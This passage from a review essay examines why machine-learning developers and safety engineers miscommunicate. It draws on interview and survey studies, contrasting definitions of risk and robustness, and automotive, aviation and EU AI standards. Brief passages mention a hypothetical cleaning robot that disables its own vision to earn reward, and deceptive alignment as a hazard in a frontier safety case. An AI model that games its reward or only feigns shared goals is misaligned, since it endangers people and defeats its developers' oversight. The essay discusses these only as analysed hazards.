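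The participants mentioned unclear roles and duties most often. Seven mentioned poor communication early in a project, and six mentioned colleagues who knew too little about ML. One data scientist spent much of their time explaining to one colleague after another how models work and why the models need particular data. Another participant wrote documentation that the people integrating the software rarely read.

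In one case, a process engineer described a project in which nobody was clear about the requirements, and other departments did not know what they could deliver. After the people involved talked directly, integration work that they had estimated at 100 hours took about two. This is one person's recollection, and the original estimate may have been poor. But nobody had to invent a new technique to save the time, so it is a fairly clear example of a problem caused by poor communication.

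In another case, a data scientist and some colleagues disagreed about whether a model's output was good. The model marked more areas as defective than human inspectors did, and the colleagues concluded that it was worse than the inspectors. The extra areas could have been real defects that the inspectors had missed, or false alarms. The paper gives only the data scientist's side, so we cannot tell who was right. A safety engineer and an ML developer could easily have the same argument about a pedestrian detector that makes a car brake more often than a human driver would.

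The participants all worked for one company and could revise or delete their statements before the researchers analysed them. A company representative introduced each interview but left before the questions began. Azamnouri and colleagues acknowledge that employees may have held back criticism, but doubt that this had much effect, because many answers were candid.

It is unclear whether these results carry over to safety engineers. Data scientists and software engineers both work with code and data, and if even they misunderstand each other, ML developers may well have more trouble with someone whose main products are a hazard analysis and a safety case. But safety engineers often work under standards that require written requirements and formal reviews, which could expose a misunderstanding early. The semiconductor company employs development engineers who carry out failure mode and effects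 analysis, a method also used in safety engineering that lists the ways something can fail and what would follow. Interviewing them might have helped answer the question, but none of the 12 participants held that job.

Repeated citation can also make the evidence look broader than it is. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), a study of job advertisements, describes collaboration and communication as persistent challenges in ML practice, but it bases this partly on work by Nahar and colleagues and by Azamnouri. It also cites a finding that nearly 20 per cent of AI-related job advertisements mention skills such as teamwork and communication. Employers evidently want these skills, but they would probably want them even in teams that already communicate well.

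### How safety engineers think their colleagues see them

Another possibility is that ML developers understand safety engineers but place little value on their work. The best figures on this are older and do not single out ML developers. In *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*, Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) report an online survey, run from July to September 2017, that received 124 full or partial responses from people who work on safety-critical systems. They asked respondents how valuable they thought their own role was and how much they thought colleagues outside safety valued it.

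Ninety-five safety practitioners answered each question. Sixty-two (65 per cent) rated the value of their own role as high or very high, but only 35 (37 per cent) thought their colleagues would do the same. Another 37 expected a medium rating, and 23 expected a low or very low one. Gleirscher and Nyokabi did not ask the colleagues, so the gap shows what safety practitioners believe about them. That belief may be wrong, but a safety engineer who expects to be ignored may raise fewer questions.

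In the written comments, 24 people described a culture that underrated or misunderstood safety, and 20 described a supportive one. One complained that engineers outside safety always try to "justify or avoid the suggestions/findings". Another wrote that safety practitioners who join a project late come across as "a late check in the box". Engineers outside safety may understand a finding well and resist it because it would delay the product. A shared understanding of the assurance problem would do little to reduce that resistance.

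Gleirscher and Nyokabi also asked about working with security engineers, who protect systems against attack. Sixty of 94 respondents agreed that safety and security engineers rarely interact while a project is setting its requirements, and 73 of 94 agreed that a lack of collaboration between them is hazardous. The survey did not include a similar question about ML developers. A new survey could easily add one and put it to both safety engineers and ML developers.

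The researchers found their volunteer respondents mostly through online groups and personal contacts, and they say the sample does not support confident general conclusions. It also dates from 2017, when fewer safety engineers would have worked with a learned component.

### The National Academies' finding

The most prominent statement that the two communities differ is the 2025 report of the US National Academies. Its first finding is that ML developers and safety engineers have different "methods, standards, and cultures", which they must reconcile to realise the potential of ML in safety-critical systems. The committee considers the resulting "safety gap" hard to bridge.

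This is the judgement of an expert committee, based on knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024. It deserves weight because the committee examined the whole field, but it does not measure how often the two professions misunderstand each other or what the consequences are. It also compares communities, so it does not show how well any two people will understand each other. People with the same training can still misunderstand each other, while sharing an office for five years can help people from different professional cultures work together well.

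The committee's examples suggest that part of the difference is technical. It writes that ML researchers do not generally model whole systems, write formal specifications or analyse failure modes. They could learn some of this from safety engineers. But safety standards also require interpretable and traceable components, and the committee notes that ML researchers are still working out how to build them. An ML developer who understood this requirement might still be unable to meet it. The committee also finds that today's ML components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, partly because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events, so it calls for redesigning the components.

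### Would talking more have helped?

The developer's question about "varying weather conditions" shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. Suppose a manufacturer plans to sell a car only in southern Spain and excludes snow from its ODD. The system engineer knows this, so the ML developer could find out in a short conversation that the training set needs no snowy images. The safety engineer knows that the car takes longer to stop on a wet road, so missing a pedestrian is more dangerous in rain, and the developer should collect plenty of rainy images. But none of the three may know whether 5,000 rainy images would be enough or the detector needs 50,000. To find out, they would need a method that they could not get just by talking to each other.

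The interviews by Heyn and colleagues offer considerable support for the explanation that methods are missing. The academic safety specialist asked whether there is a good measure of variety in data, and the developers wanted to know much the same thing. When people on both sides ask for the same missing tool, misunderstanding is probably not the main problem. Four interviewees also said that they could see only an ML model's inputs and outputs. In ordinary software, engineers trace how a fault in one part spreads until the system fails, which requires dividing the software into parts and studying how each one can fail. The interviewees could not do this with a learned component.

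Safety practitioners had similar doubts in 2017, when Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked them whether the applicable standards and methods were adequate for ensuring safety in seven fields. For applications based on AI and ML, 48 of 101 respondents chose "not adequate", the worst result of the seven. Another 23 chose "slightly adequate", eight chose "adequate", nobody chose "very adequate" and 22 did not know. These are opinions, and some respondents may have had little experience of ML. But they suggest that many safety engineers already thought their methods were inadequate for ML before discussing them with ML developers.

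Missing methods is the best-supported of the rival explanations, but it does not explain everything. The semiconductor company's departments needed no new method to cut 100 hours of work to two. Missing methods and poor communication can also make each other worse. Without an accepted measure of variety, a safety engineer cannot state a data requirement precisely and is more likely to write something like "varying weather conditions".

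There is less evidence that supplier secrecy is a cause. The developer who supplied most of the quotations said that an ML model was a black box because "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". In such a case, the safety engineer may ask the right question and the supplier may understand it, but the supplier declines to answer. Heyn and colleagues count intellectual property protection among the root causes and recommend making it less restrictive. But they based their account of causes on an analysis of the interviewees' wording, and both statements they quote on this point come from that one developer, who also said that a neural network is a black box in itself.

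Both statements could be true. If a supplier handed over all of a network's parameters, the network would not be much easier to understand, since there may be millions of them. But suppliers can also withhold information that a safety engineer could use without interpreting the network, such as a description of the training data or the results of tests in heavy rain. Two participants in the study by Azamnouri and colleagues said that even within a company, restrictions on sharing data made the data harder to find and use.

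Time pressure and understaffing also play some part. Four participants at the semiconductor company said there were too few staff, and one data scientist had enough project work for several people. In the 2017 survey, 43 of 95 respondents said that schedure pressure had a high negative impact on safety activities, and another 31 said the impact was medium. But more respondents saw a high impact from inexperienced safety engineers (56 of 98) and from erroneous hazard analyses (56 of 97). Only 36 of 99 said that economic factors often had a strong influence on how people handled hazards, and Gleirscher and Nyokabi concluded that resources occasionally, but not typically, govern safety practitioners' performance.

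Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, put more weight on resources. They write that teams building products with ML rarely adopt traditional hazard analysis, mainly because it depends on highly experienced safety experts and takes a lot of time and labour. If they are right, many ML developers may never have worked with a safety engineer, so the two groups have had little opportunity to misunderstand each other. But this is a position paper that argues for making hazard analysis easier, and it does not measure how often teams skip the analysis or why.

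Unclear responsibilities may matter as much as any of these. They were the most common complaint at the semiconductor company, and Azamnouri and colleagues blame its practice of drawing people from different departments into each project. In the 2017 survey, 56 safety practitioners said their role was clearly defined and 30 said it was not. Some of the 30 reported having too little authority or that decisions came late. Even when everyone on a project understands a hazard, it may not be turned into a data requirement if nobody has that job. A shared model could help if it assigned the job to someone. However, two respondents said that clear roles let other engineers push all responsibility for safety onto the safety team.

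Poor communication can itself leave people short of time. The data scientist who had several people's work to do also kept explaining the basics of ML to different colleagues. More staff would have helped, but so would colleagues who already knew why a model needs particular data.

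## What do the professions mean by safety, risk and assurance?

Safety engineers and ML developers share many words, and a misunderstanding over a shared word can be harder to notice than one over unfamiliar jargon. A safety engineer who has never heard of a loss function will ask what it is. But if an ML developer says that a new version of a detector has "lower risk", the safety engineer already has a meaning for "risk" and sees no reason to ask.

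### Two ways to calculate risk

In statistical learning theory, the mathematics behind much of ML, risk means expected loss. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, gives the standard formula:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Here X is an input such as an image, Y is the correct label, h is the model, h(X) is its output and L is the loss function. E is the average over every input the model could meet, with common inputs counting for more. Nobody knows exactly how common each input is, so developers average over m labelled examples instead:

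R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

This average is the empirical risk, and training looks for a model that makes it small.

Safety engineers usually work with a definition of risk like the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives that definition as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

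These definitions are similar because both account for how often something goes wrong and how bad it is. They would be nearly the same if L measured injuries and the average covered the vehicle's whole working life. But L usually measures prediction error, and the average covers a data set.

Suppose an ML developer tests two versions of the warehouse detector on 9,000 images without a person and 1,000 images with one. The numbers are invented.

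| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 300 | 100 |
| Missed people | 10 | 30 |
| Average loss if every error costs 1 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Average loss if a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

If every error counts as a loss of 1, the average loss falls by more than half, and the developer can truthfully report a lower risk. But the new version misses three times as many people, and a miss makes the vehicle drive at somebody, whereas a false alarm only makes it stop unnecessarily. A safety engineer who copies "risk reduced by 58 per cent" into the safety case has recorded an improvement when the hazard got worse.

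The last row shows a partial remedy, which is to weight a miss 100 times as heavily as a false alarm so that the average loss rises with the danger. ML developers know how to train with unequal weights, but the figure of 100 has to come from someone who knows how a collision harms a person.

Varshney's main argument concerns the problems that remain even when the cost is well chosen. He defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Risk here is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities. Training that minimises average loss addresses only the risk, and does so imperfectly because the usual loss function compares only the output with the label. Missing a person two metres ahead therefore incurs the same loss as missing one twenty metres away, unless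 the developer makes the loss depend on the input as well.

The uncertainty comes from the data. The data in use may be distributed differently from the training data (distribution shift), and sometimes nobody can find out by how much. Even without distribution shift, the training data may include no examples of rare situations. The model still produces an output in those situations, but the output depends on assumptions built into the learning method rather than on the data.

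Varshney also points out that a deployed system meets a limited number of cases, so its actual record can be much worse than its long-run average. If doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, he argues, its maximum error matters more than its average error. One of his suggestions borrows the idea of a safety margin. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions, and let R\*(θ) be the lowest risk that any model could achieve if the developer knew them. The developer then looks for the model h that minimises

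max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R\*(θ)]

The developer prepares for the conditions in which the model falls furthest short of the best possible model. This is closer to how a safety engineer thinks, but somebody still has to decide which conditions θ may include. If nobody thinks of people crouching at low shelves, the maximum will not cover them.

Average loss is still a sensible measure for some applications. Varshney separates applications such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors can do serious harm, from those such as choosing the top news story on a web portal. The portal's developers can test on millions of clicks, and a bad choice hurts nobody, so average loss is the right measure. An ML developer who learned the trade on such products has good reason to think in averages.

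*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer version of the argument, extends it to machines such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. These have too many possible outcomes for anyone to list, let alone judge how harmful each would be. The paper also notes that a model can sometimes decline to answer and leave the case to a person, but not when the decision has to come within milliseconds.

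### Failure, robustness and validation

"Error" and "failure" cause similar trouble. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions from an international vocabulary standard for software and systems engineering. An error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the form an error takes in the software. A failure occurs when the system can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits. ML developers, however, usually use "error" to mean a wrong output.

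Suppose the requirement allows the detector to miss 1 per cent of people, and it misses someone crouching. The developer counts an error. By Khlaaf's definition, the detector may not have failed, because its miss rate is still within the limit. The project team could truthfully report "no failures this quarter" even if the vehicle had driven at several people. Safety engineers in the car industry call this kind of problem a performance insufficiency, meaning a limit of a component that can cause harm although nothing has broken. If the ML developer doesn't know the term, the people who analyse such insufficiencies may never hear about the misses.

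The meaning of "robustness" varies even among people who write safety cases for AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. An ML developer might mean that the detector finds almost as many people after someone adds random noise to the test images. A security specialist might mean that an attacker cannot fool it with a specially printed T-shirt. A safety engineer might mean that it still works in dust or with a dirty lens. If the safety case contains the claim "the detector is robust" and the only evidence is a test with random noise, all three could approve it, even though the test addresses only the developer's meaning.

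ML developers use a validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training, to compare versions of a model during development. System engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the finished system does what its users need in its real surroundings. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best validation score, 98 per cent. That score is probably slightly too high, because the chosen version may have done well on those images partly by chance, so the developer keeps a separate set of images for the final test. But a safety engineer who reads "validated at 98 per cent" may think that someone has already tried the detector in the warehouse.

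### Is a system safe if it does what people intended?

Khlaaf's main complaint is that many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people want. She argues that this confuses a safety property with a system requirement, which expresses what the people responsible for a system want from it. She regards alignment with human values as one kind of system requirement, and defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way.

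Her example is an automated car that has to turn at a junction. The system requirement is that the car shall move into the correct lane for the turn. A safety requirement is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that cuts sharply in front of a motorcyclist could still meet the system requirement. If a project treats the two kinds of requirement as the same, the team tests whether the car reaches the correct lane, but nobody is responsible for checking how the manoeuvre affects the motorcyclist.

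Khlaaf thinks this confusion has let developers avoid responsibility for safety, because they can call a system safe once it does what they intended. She thinks developers need a risk assessment even if their stated intent is to prevent harm, because a complex system can do harm in ways they did not foresee. She concludes that alignment is not sufficient for safety and that people should not treat it as a subset of safety.

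Those who count alignment as part of safety can accept most of this argument but reject its last step. Guide 51 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which surely includes a system that pursues a goal nobody intended. If a cleaning robot switches off its own vision to earn its reward and then runs into someone, its misalignment helped to cause the injury. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, describe goal misspecification (giving a system the wrong goal) as a well-established hazard. One of the two hazardous events in their worked example is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. On this view, alignment research is part of safety, though not all of it, because it reduces a hazard, much as better brakes do.

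This reply seems right, because Khlaaf herself says that safety covers harm from failed attempts to meet the intent as well as harm from the intent itself. She rightly warns that an aligned system can be unsafe, but she doesn't show that alignment lies outside safety. How much alignment matters depends on the system. Alignment is barely a concern for a pedestrian detector, which only labels images, but it could be the main concern for an AI agent that chooses how to complete a task.

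### Assurance of what, and against whom?

A safety engineer expects assurance to justify confidence in a particular claim about a system, but the phrase "AI assurance" often covers more. In *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), Zhao (2026) includes under this term testing, evaluation, audit, certification, argument and governance. An ML supplier could therefore deliver an "assurance report" that consists of test scores when the safety engineer expected an argument connecting those scores to a hazard.

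Zhao also distinguishes "safe AI", which describes the model, from the "safe use of AI", which describes a deployed system with its users, surroundings and backups. He prefers the second phrase because he agrees with the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that a high-risk system should not depend too heavily on an ML component that is hard to explain. Engineers can put simpler components around it, such as monitors, and argue that the whole system is safe. If a supplier assures only the model, most of that argument still has to be made.

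Zhao mainly discusses a more basic problem, which is that Chinese computer scientists use the same word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Safety is roughly about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm that attackers and other threats may do to the system. Suppose a safety case claims that an automated car is protected against every hazard the team identified. An attacker could invalidate this claim by installing a fake software update that changes how readily the car detects objects. Zhao worries that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may check only whether the hazard analysis was thorough and never ask for evidence that the car rejects fake updates.

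This is a thought experiment, and Zhao reports no project in which it happened. He accepts that safety and security affect each other, as the false update shows, but he thinks engineers have to name them separately before they can study how they interact. English speakers have two words and can still confuse the two ideas, so separate words help but are not enough.

### How far apart are the definitions of "AI safety"?

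In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) measured how much the choice of definition matters. They used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and general ML. Roytburg and Miller had already sorted papers from some of the same conferences with a different scheme, so Silva and Oduro could compare the labels on 4,317 papers in both collections.

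Roytburg and Miller's scheme labelled 1,882 of these papers "safety", but Silva and Oduro's gave only 27.3 per cent of them that label. It put 31.0 per cent under reliability, 32.1 per cent under general ML and 9.6 per cent under ethics. The schemes overlapped much more on ethics, where 81.1 per cent of the 2,091 papers with that label in Roytburg and Miller's scheme also had it in Silva and Oduro's.

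Silva and Oduro explain that the other scheme follows a broad research agenda in which safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Their own definition is narrower and covers work on highly capable systems that might escape control, help someone do serious harm or pursue the wrong goals. They chose it because AI companies mostly use this definition in their safety frameworks to decide which risks require action. Counting Silva and Oduro's reliability papers as safety raises the agreement to about 58 per cent. Many of the remaining papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning.

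Language models applied both sets of definitions, so the comparison does not show how often people disagree. Random mistakes by Silva and Oduro's model probably explain only a small part of the gap, because a second model that repeated the sorting agreed with it on an estimated 95 per cent of papers. However, most papers in the collection have nothing to do with safety and were probably easy to sort.

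Silva and Oduro's scheme classifies work on a language model's resistance to attack as safety, but the same work on a narrow vision model as reliability. This would put the robustness of a pedestrian detector outside "AI safety", although a safety engineer would consider it an obvious safety problem. Nearly three-quarters of the papers that the scheme labelled "safety" are about interpreting the insides of models, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended, so a safety engineer who searched those papers for help with a detector would mostly find other subjects.

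Developers who build products on other people's models seem to have yet another idea of safety. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 16 such developers in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They asked the developers what they considered with regard to AI safety, without defining the term. One mentioned answers that were offensive or broke local law. Another listed attempts to get round a model's restrictions, stolen data, serious bugs in code written by a model, racist outputs and invented facts. A third thought first of privacy and of whether documents supported the model's answers.

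None of these three mentioned physical injury, which is central to traditional safety standards. This is unsurprising, because Gao and colleagues did not look for people who work on safety-critical systems, and only two of the 16 did. The interviewers also redirected anyone who brought up carbon emissions or superintelligent machines, so the answers are not evidence of how widely developers worry about those. Still, if a safety engineer asked such a developer, "Have you tested it for safety?", the developer could truthfully answer yes after checking only for insults and leaks of private data.

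### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have borrowed the safety case from older industries. Feakins and colleagues object that these safety cases often leave out much of the original method. In safety engineering, a team begins by describing the system and its context and identifying the hazards. It then removes or reduces them, records the risks that remain, and continues this work until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues think work on frontier AI focuses too much on whether a finished model has dangerous capabilities at release. They give the contrasting example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, not just because they passed the final tests.

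Feakins and colleagues also criticise how researchers choose the hazards. One influential proposal, by Joshua Clymer and others, covers only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. A model that flatters its users could cause psychological harm or reinforce bias well below that level. The question is fair, but the top-level goal in their own worked example is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", so the example does not show how to argue about smaller harms.

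Their example does show what controls throughout a system's life might look like. A model may be able to help with chemical or biological weapons because its training data contain relevant information, and the developer cannot remove all of it. The developer then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. A named person has to accept this risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

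Clymer and others limited the harms they considered so that they could concentrate on the most serious ones, and they noted that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Lee and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency and the University of Ottawa, give broader reasons for treating AI differently. Nobody designs a large model to a full specification, so developers discover many of its capabilities only by testing it after training. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools it is given. The supplier may change a model without telling a company that builds on it, which an aircraft manufacturer would not expect of certified software. Lee and colleagues conclude that a safety case for AI has to rely more on observed behaviour and that developers must keep updating it.

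These reasons support more testing after training, but they don't justify waiting until then to think about hazards. A developer who cannot predict every capability can still decide which data to leave out of training. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs, which would move at least part of the argument to the stage that Feakins and colleagues say safety cases neglect.

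Feakins and colleagues raise a harder problem with risk itself. If a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the severity would seem to be infinite, so multiplying likelihood by severity would give no useful answer. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows developers to stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the severity really is infinite, no effort is disproportionate, so people would still have to agree on how to treat such harms before the principle could help.

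### Would a glossary be enough?

A team can check whether a disagreement is only verbal by replacing the disputed word with what each person means by it. In the example of the two detectors, the ML developer and the safety engineer would agree that there were fewer errors overall and more missed people, and could still disagree only about which version to install. The team can also avoid confusion over "validation" by writing "score on the images used to choose the model" or "trial in the warehouse" instead. The same is true of some frontier AI vocabulary. According to Feakins and colleagues, a "threat model" seems to be much the same as a "hazardous event".

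A glossary of these terms would help only if people used it, and someone who thinks they already know what "risk" means has little reason to look it up. Zhao therefore wants the distinction between safety and security to appear in requirements documents, review checklists and course materials, where people would see it without looking for it. He proposes a table of terms but has not tested whether it prevents misunderstandings. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem more simply in their survey of 86 practitioners by asking about specific kinds of failure instead of "AI safety", so the respondents did not need to share a definition. A safety engineer could likewise ask, "How often does it miss someone crouching?"

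Other disagreements are about what to protect, so changing the terminology would not resolve them. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, and they leave society to judge that cost. They note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft. The catastrophe threshold in Clymer's proposal also reflects a judgment about what to protect, and people who understand it can still disagree about whether a safety case should ignore an accident that kills ten people.

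They can also disagree about whose harm counts. Silva and Oduro found that only 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. Some of this gap follows from the study's definitions, which usually assign social bias to ethics. But the study also recorded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its label, and only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the other papers on race had found that filters for toxic language, which many people would call a safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English.

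If a vehicle's detector misses children more often than adults, an ML developer may call this a fairness problem, but it belongs in the hazard analysis whatever it is called, because a child could be hit. A language filter that wrongly blocks some people's speech causes no physical injury, so a team that follows a traditional safety standard could leave it out of the safety case even if they understood every term. Whether they should include it depends on whether safety covers being able to speak and be heard, and somebody has to decide that before a glossary can record the answer.

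## Why have standards and research communities not produced a common model?

Engineers usually rely on standards to settle what words mean, who must produce which evidence, and how much evidence is enough. A standard for ML safety could have become the common model that Fang and Johnson wanted. Instead, standards bodies have written separate documents for assuring different kinds of things, including a trained component, a vehicle function and a whole company.

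### What each document assures

The car industry alone has three relevant standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a bug. ISO 21448 deals with performance insufficiencies, where nothing has broken, and with gaps in a function's specification. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends the other two to AI. It covers data sets, testing and monitoring on the road, and includes a causal model of how errors arise in an AI system. ISO left out hazard analysis because engineers already do it for the whole vehicle under the other standards.

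In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on ML since 2019. Its slides for the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft built around the "ML constituent", which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, assured as a single unit. The first issue will allow only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and the model must not keep learning in use. It will also exclude the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December.

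Other documents apply across sectors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers safety functions, which keep a machine in a safe state or return it to one. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. TR 5469 contains no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will. In May 2026, the German standards institute DIN still listed the first part of TS 22440 as a project on its page for it, *Artificial intelligence*.

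European standards bodies are also writing standards to support the European Union's AI Act. The first to gain official recognition, EN 18286, covers an organisation's quality management system, the policies and procedures it uses to control its work. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), authorities will presume that providers of high-risk AI comply with Article 17 of the Act if they follow this standard. CEN and CENELEC released a draft of a companion standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May.

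| Document | What it assures | Sources of error | Evidence, and from whom | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in a vehicle | Hardware faults and mistakes in design | Hardware fault rates and proof of a sound software process, from car makers and suppliers | Published (2018 edition) |
| ISO 21448 | A vehicle function that depends on sensing its surroundings | Poor performance, gaps in the specification, triggering conditions | Analysis and tests of driving scenarios, from car makers and suppliers | Published (2022 edition) |
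| ISO/PAS 8800 | An AI system inside a vehicle | Malfunctions and insufficiencies of the AI system, including its data | An assurance argument for the particular project, from the AI system's developers | Published December 2024 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | An ML constituent in an aircraft or in air traffic control | Development errors and unintended behaviour | Records showing that the developer met a list of objectives, which grows with the safety effect | Draft in October 2026 |
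| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | A safety function that uses AI, or one that guards against AI | Missing specifications, limited test coverage, unpredictability, drift | None required; advice for developers of safety-related systems | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same as TR 5469 | AI properties and risk factors | Requirements in Part 1, for use alongside functional safety standards | Project in May 2026 |
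| EN 18286 | An organisation that provides high-risk AI | Weak procedures | A quality management system, from the provider | Published 2026 |

A company could have excellent procedures and still train a poor detector, and a vehicle with a good detector could still be unsafe because its brakes are too weak. So someone who says that a product "meets the AI safety standard" may have shown very little of what a colleague in another profession assumes.

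### One detector in the dark

A car's pedestrian detector might miss people on unlit streets for several reasons. The National Academies report points out that an image taken in low light can itself be ambiguous, and that detectors also make mistakes when their training data have gaps or a situation is uncommon.

Under ISO 21448, the team would start from the function, braking for pedestrians. The function has a performance insufficiency, and darkness is the triggering condition. The team could add a thermal camera, make the car drive more slowly at night or exclude unlit streets from its ODD. If nobody had specified that the car must cope with unlit streets, the team would also record a gap in the specification.

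Under ISO/PAS 8800, the team would look at the AI system and its data. It would check, for example, how many night images were in the training set and whether labellers had marked pedestrians who were barely visible. The team might then require the data set to contain a certain number of labelled pedestrians on unlit streets, and it would use evidence that it does in its assurance argument.

Suppose a manufacturer puts the detector on an aircraft to spot people on the taxiway. The aviation draft requires engineers to first assess how serious a failure would be. If a missed person could die, the failure would probably be rated too serious for the team to use the draft. If the detector only supported a pilot who was also keeping watch, the team might be able to use it, and the misses would count against the performance required of the ML constituent. The committee's slides describe safety in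 ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That sounds more like an ML developer's view than a safety engineer's, although the draft derives the required performance from the needs of the whole system.

These answers are compatible, but the car team has to know the cause before it knows which document to use. ISO 26262 would apply if an electronic fault had darkened the picture, ISO 21448 if the camera worked but could not collect enough light, and ISO/PAS 8800 if there were too few night images. A safety engineer could order a better camera while an ML developer collected 20,000 more night images, and one of them might be wasting money. The team could first ask people to find the pedestrians in the missed images. If they can't see anyone either, more images from the same camera will probably not help much.

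### How much of the difficulty comes from AI?

*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that standards and research separate "AI-related" safety problems too sharply from other safety problems. The position paper, by researchers in Braunschweig and engineers from companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. One is the open environment, because nobody can foresee every situation a car will meet. The other is specific to AI and includes whether the data set is sufficient and how the trained model behaves when its input changes slightly.

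Nolte and colleagues think many problems that people blame on AI come from the open environment. A programmer who wrote every line of an automated car's software by hand would still have to anticipate children running out from behind vans, and to turn "drive safely" into tests that each part could pass or fail. They write that the difficulty of defining such tests does not depend at all on how engineers build the system.

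Fang and Johnson compare a fixed-route vehicle with a self-guided one. The two differ in both environment and technology, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from ML. A better comparison would replace the fixed-route vehicle with one that uses hand-written vision software and operates around the same people as the self-guided one. The hand-written software would probably be worse at detecting people, but engineers could trace why it missed someone.

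Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing hazards at the level of the vehicle's behaviour before asking what causes them. In their invented example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users, and the hazardous behaviour is driving too fast to stop in time. The team then looks for causes and finds that nobody specified that hidden areas might contain people. This omission would be a mistake with any technology. If the car uses ML, it also leads to a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

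This method lets the three car standards share one hazard analysis. But the example shows that separating the causes does not fully separate the work, since a gap in the specification became a gap in the data. Nolte and colleagues call the example rough and did not try the method on a real project. They also say that nobody has yet fully worked out how to link descriptions of behaviour to the needs of AI development. ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to trace safety requirements from the vehicle to the AI system, but they say it gives no specific method for doing so.

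ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI Act differ even on what counts as AI. ISO/PAS 8800 limits it to models that work "without being completely defined by human knowledge", which excludes software that only follows hand-written rules. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and Nolte and colleagues think this could include any sufficiently complex rule-based system. That reading is probably too broad, because a recital of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Still, a company whose product combines rules and learned parts may need legal advice on which parts each definition covers.

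TR 5469 even contains two definitions of risk. The first is the safety engineer's usual definition, and the second is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be positive, as with an unexpectedly good sales year. To avoid confusion, the document states that it uses only the first from that point on. Neither definition is the expected loss that an ML developer calculates.

### Rules for all sectors and rules for one

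The AI Act is a "horizontal" law, which applies across sectors, while the rules for cars or aircraft are "vertical". The EU handles overlaps between the two differently for different products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. For cars, civil aviation and railways, the EU relies mainly on each sector's own laws to bring in the requirements. A supplier that sold similar detectors for a medical robot and a car could therefore have to follow the AI Act directly for the first and car law for the second.

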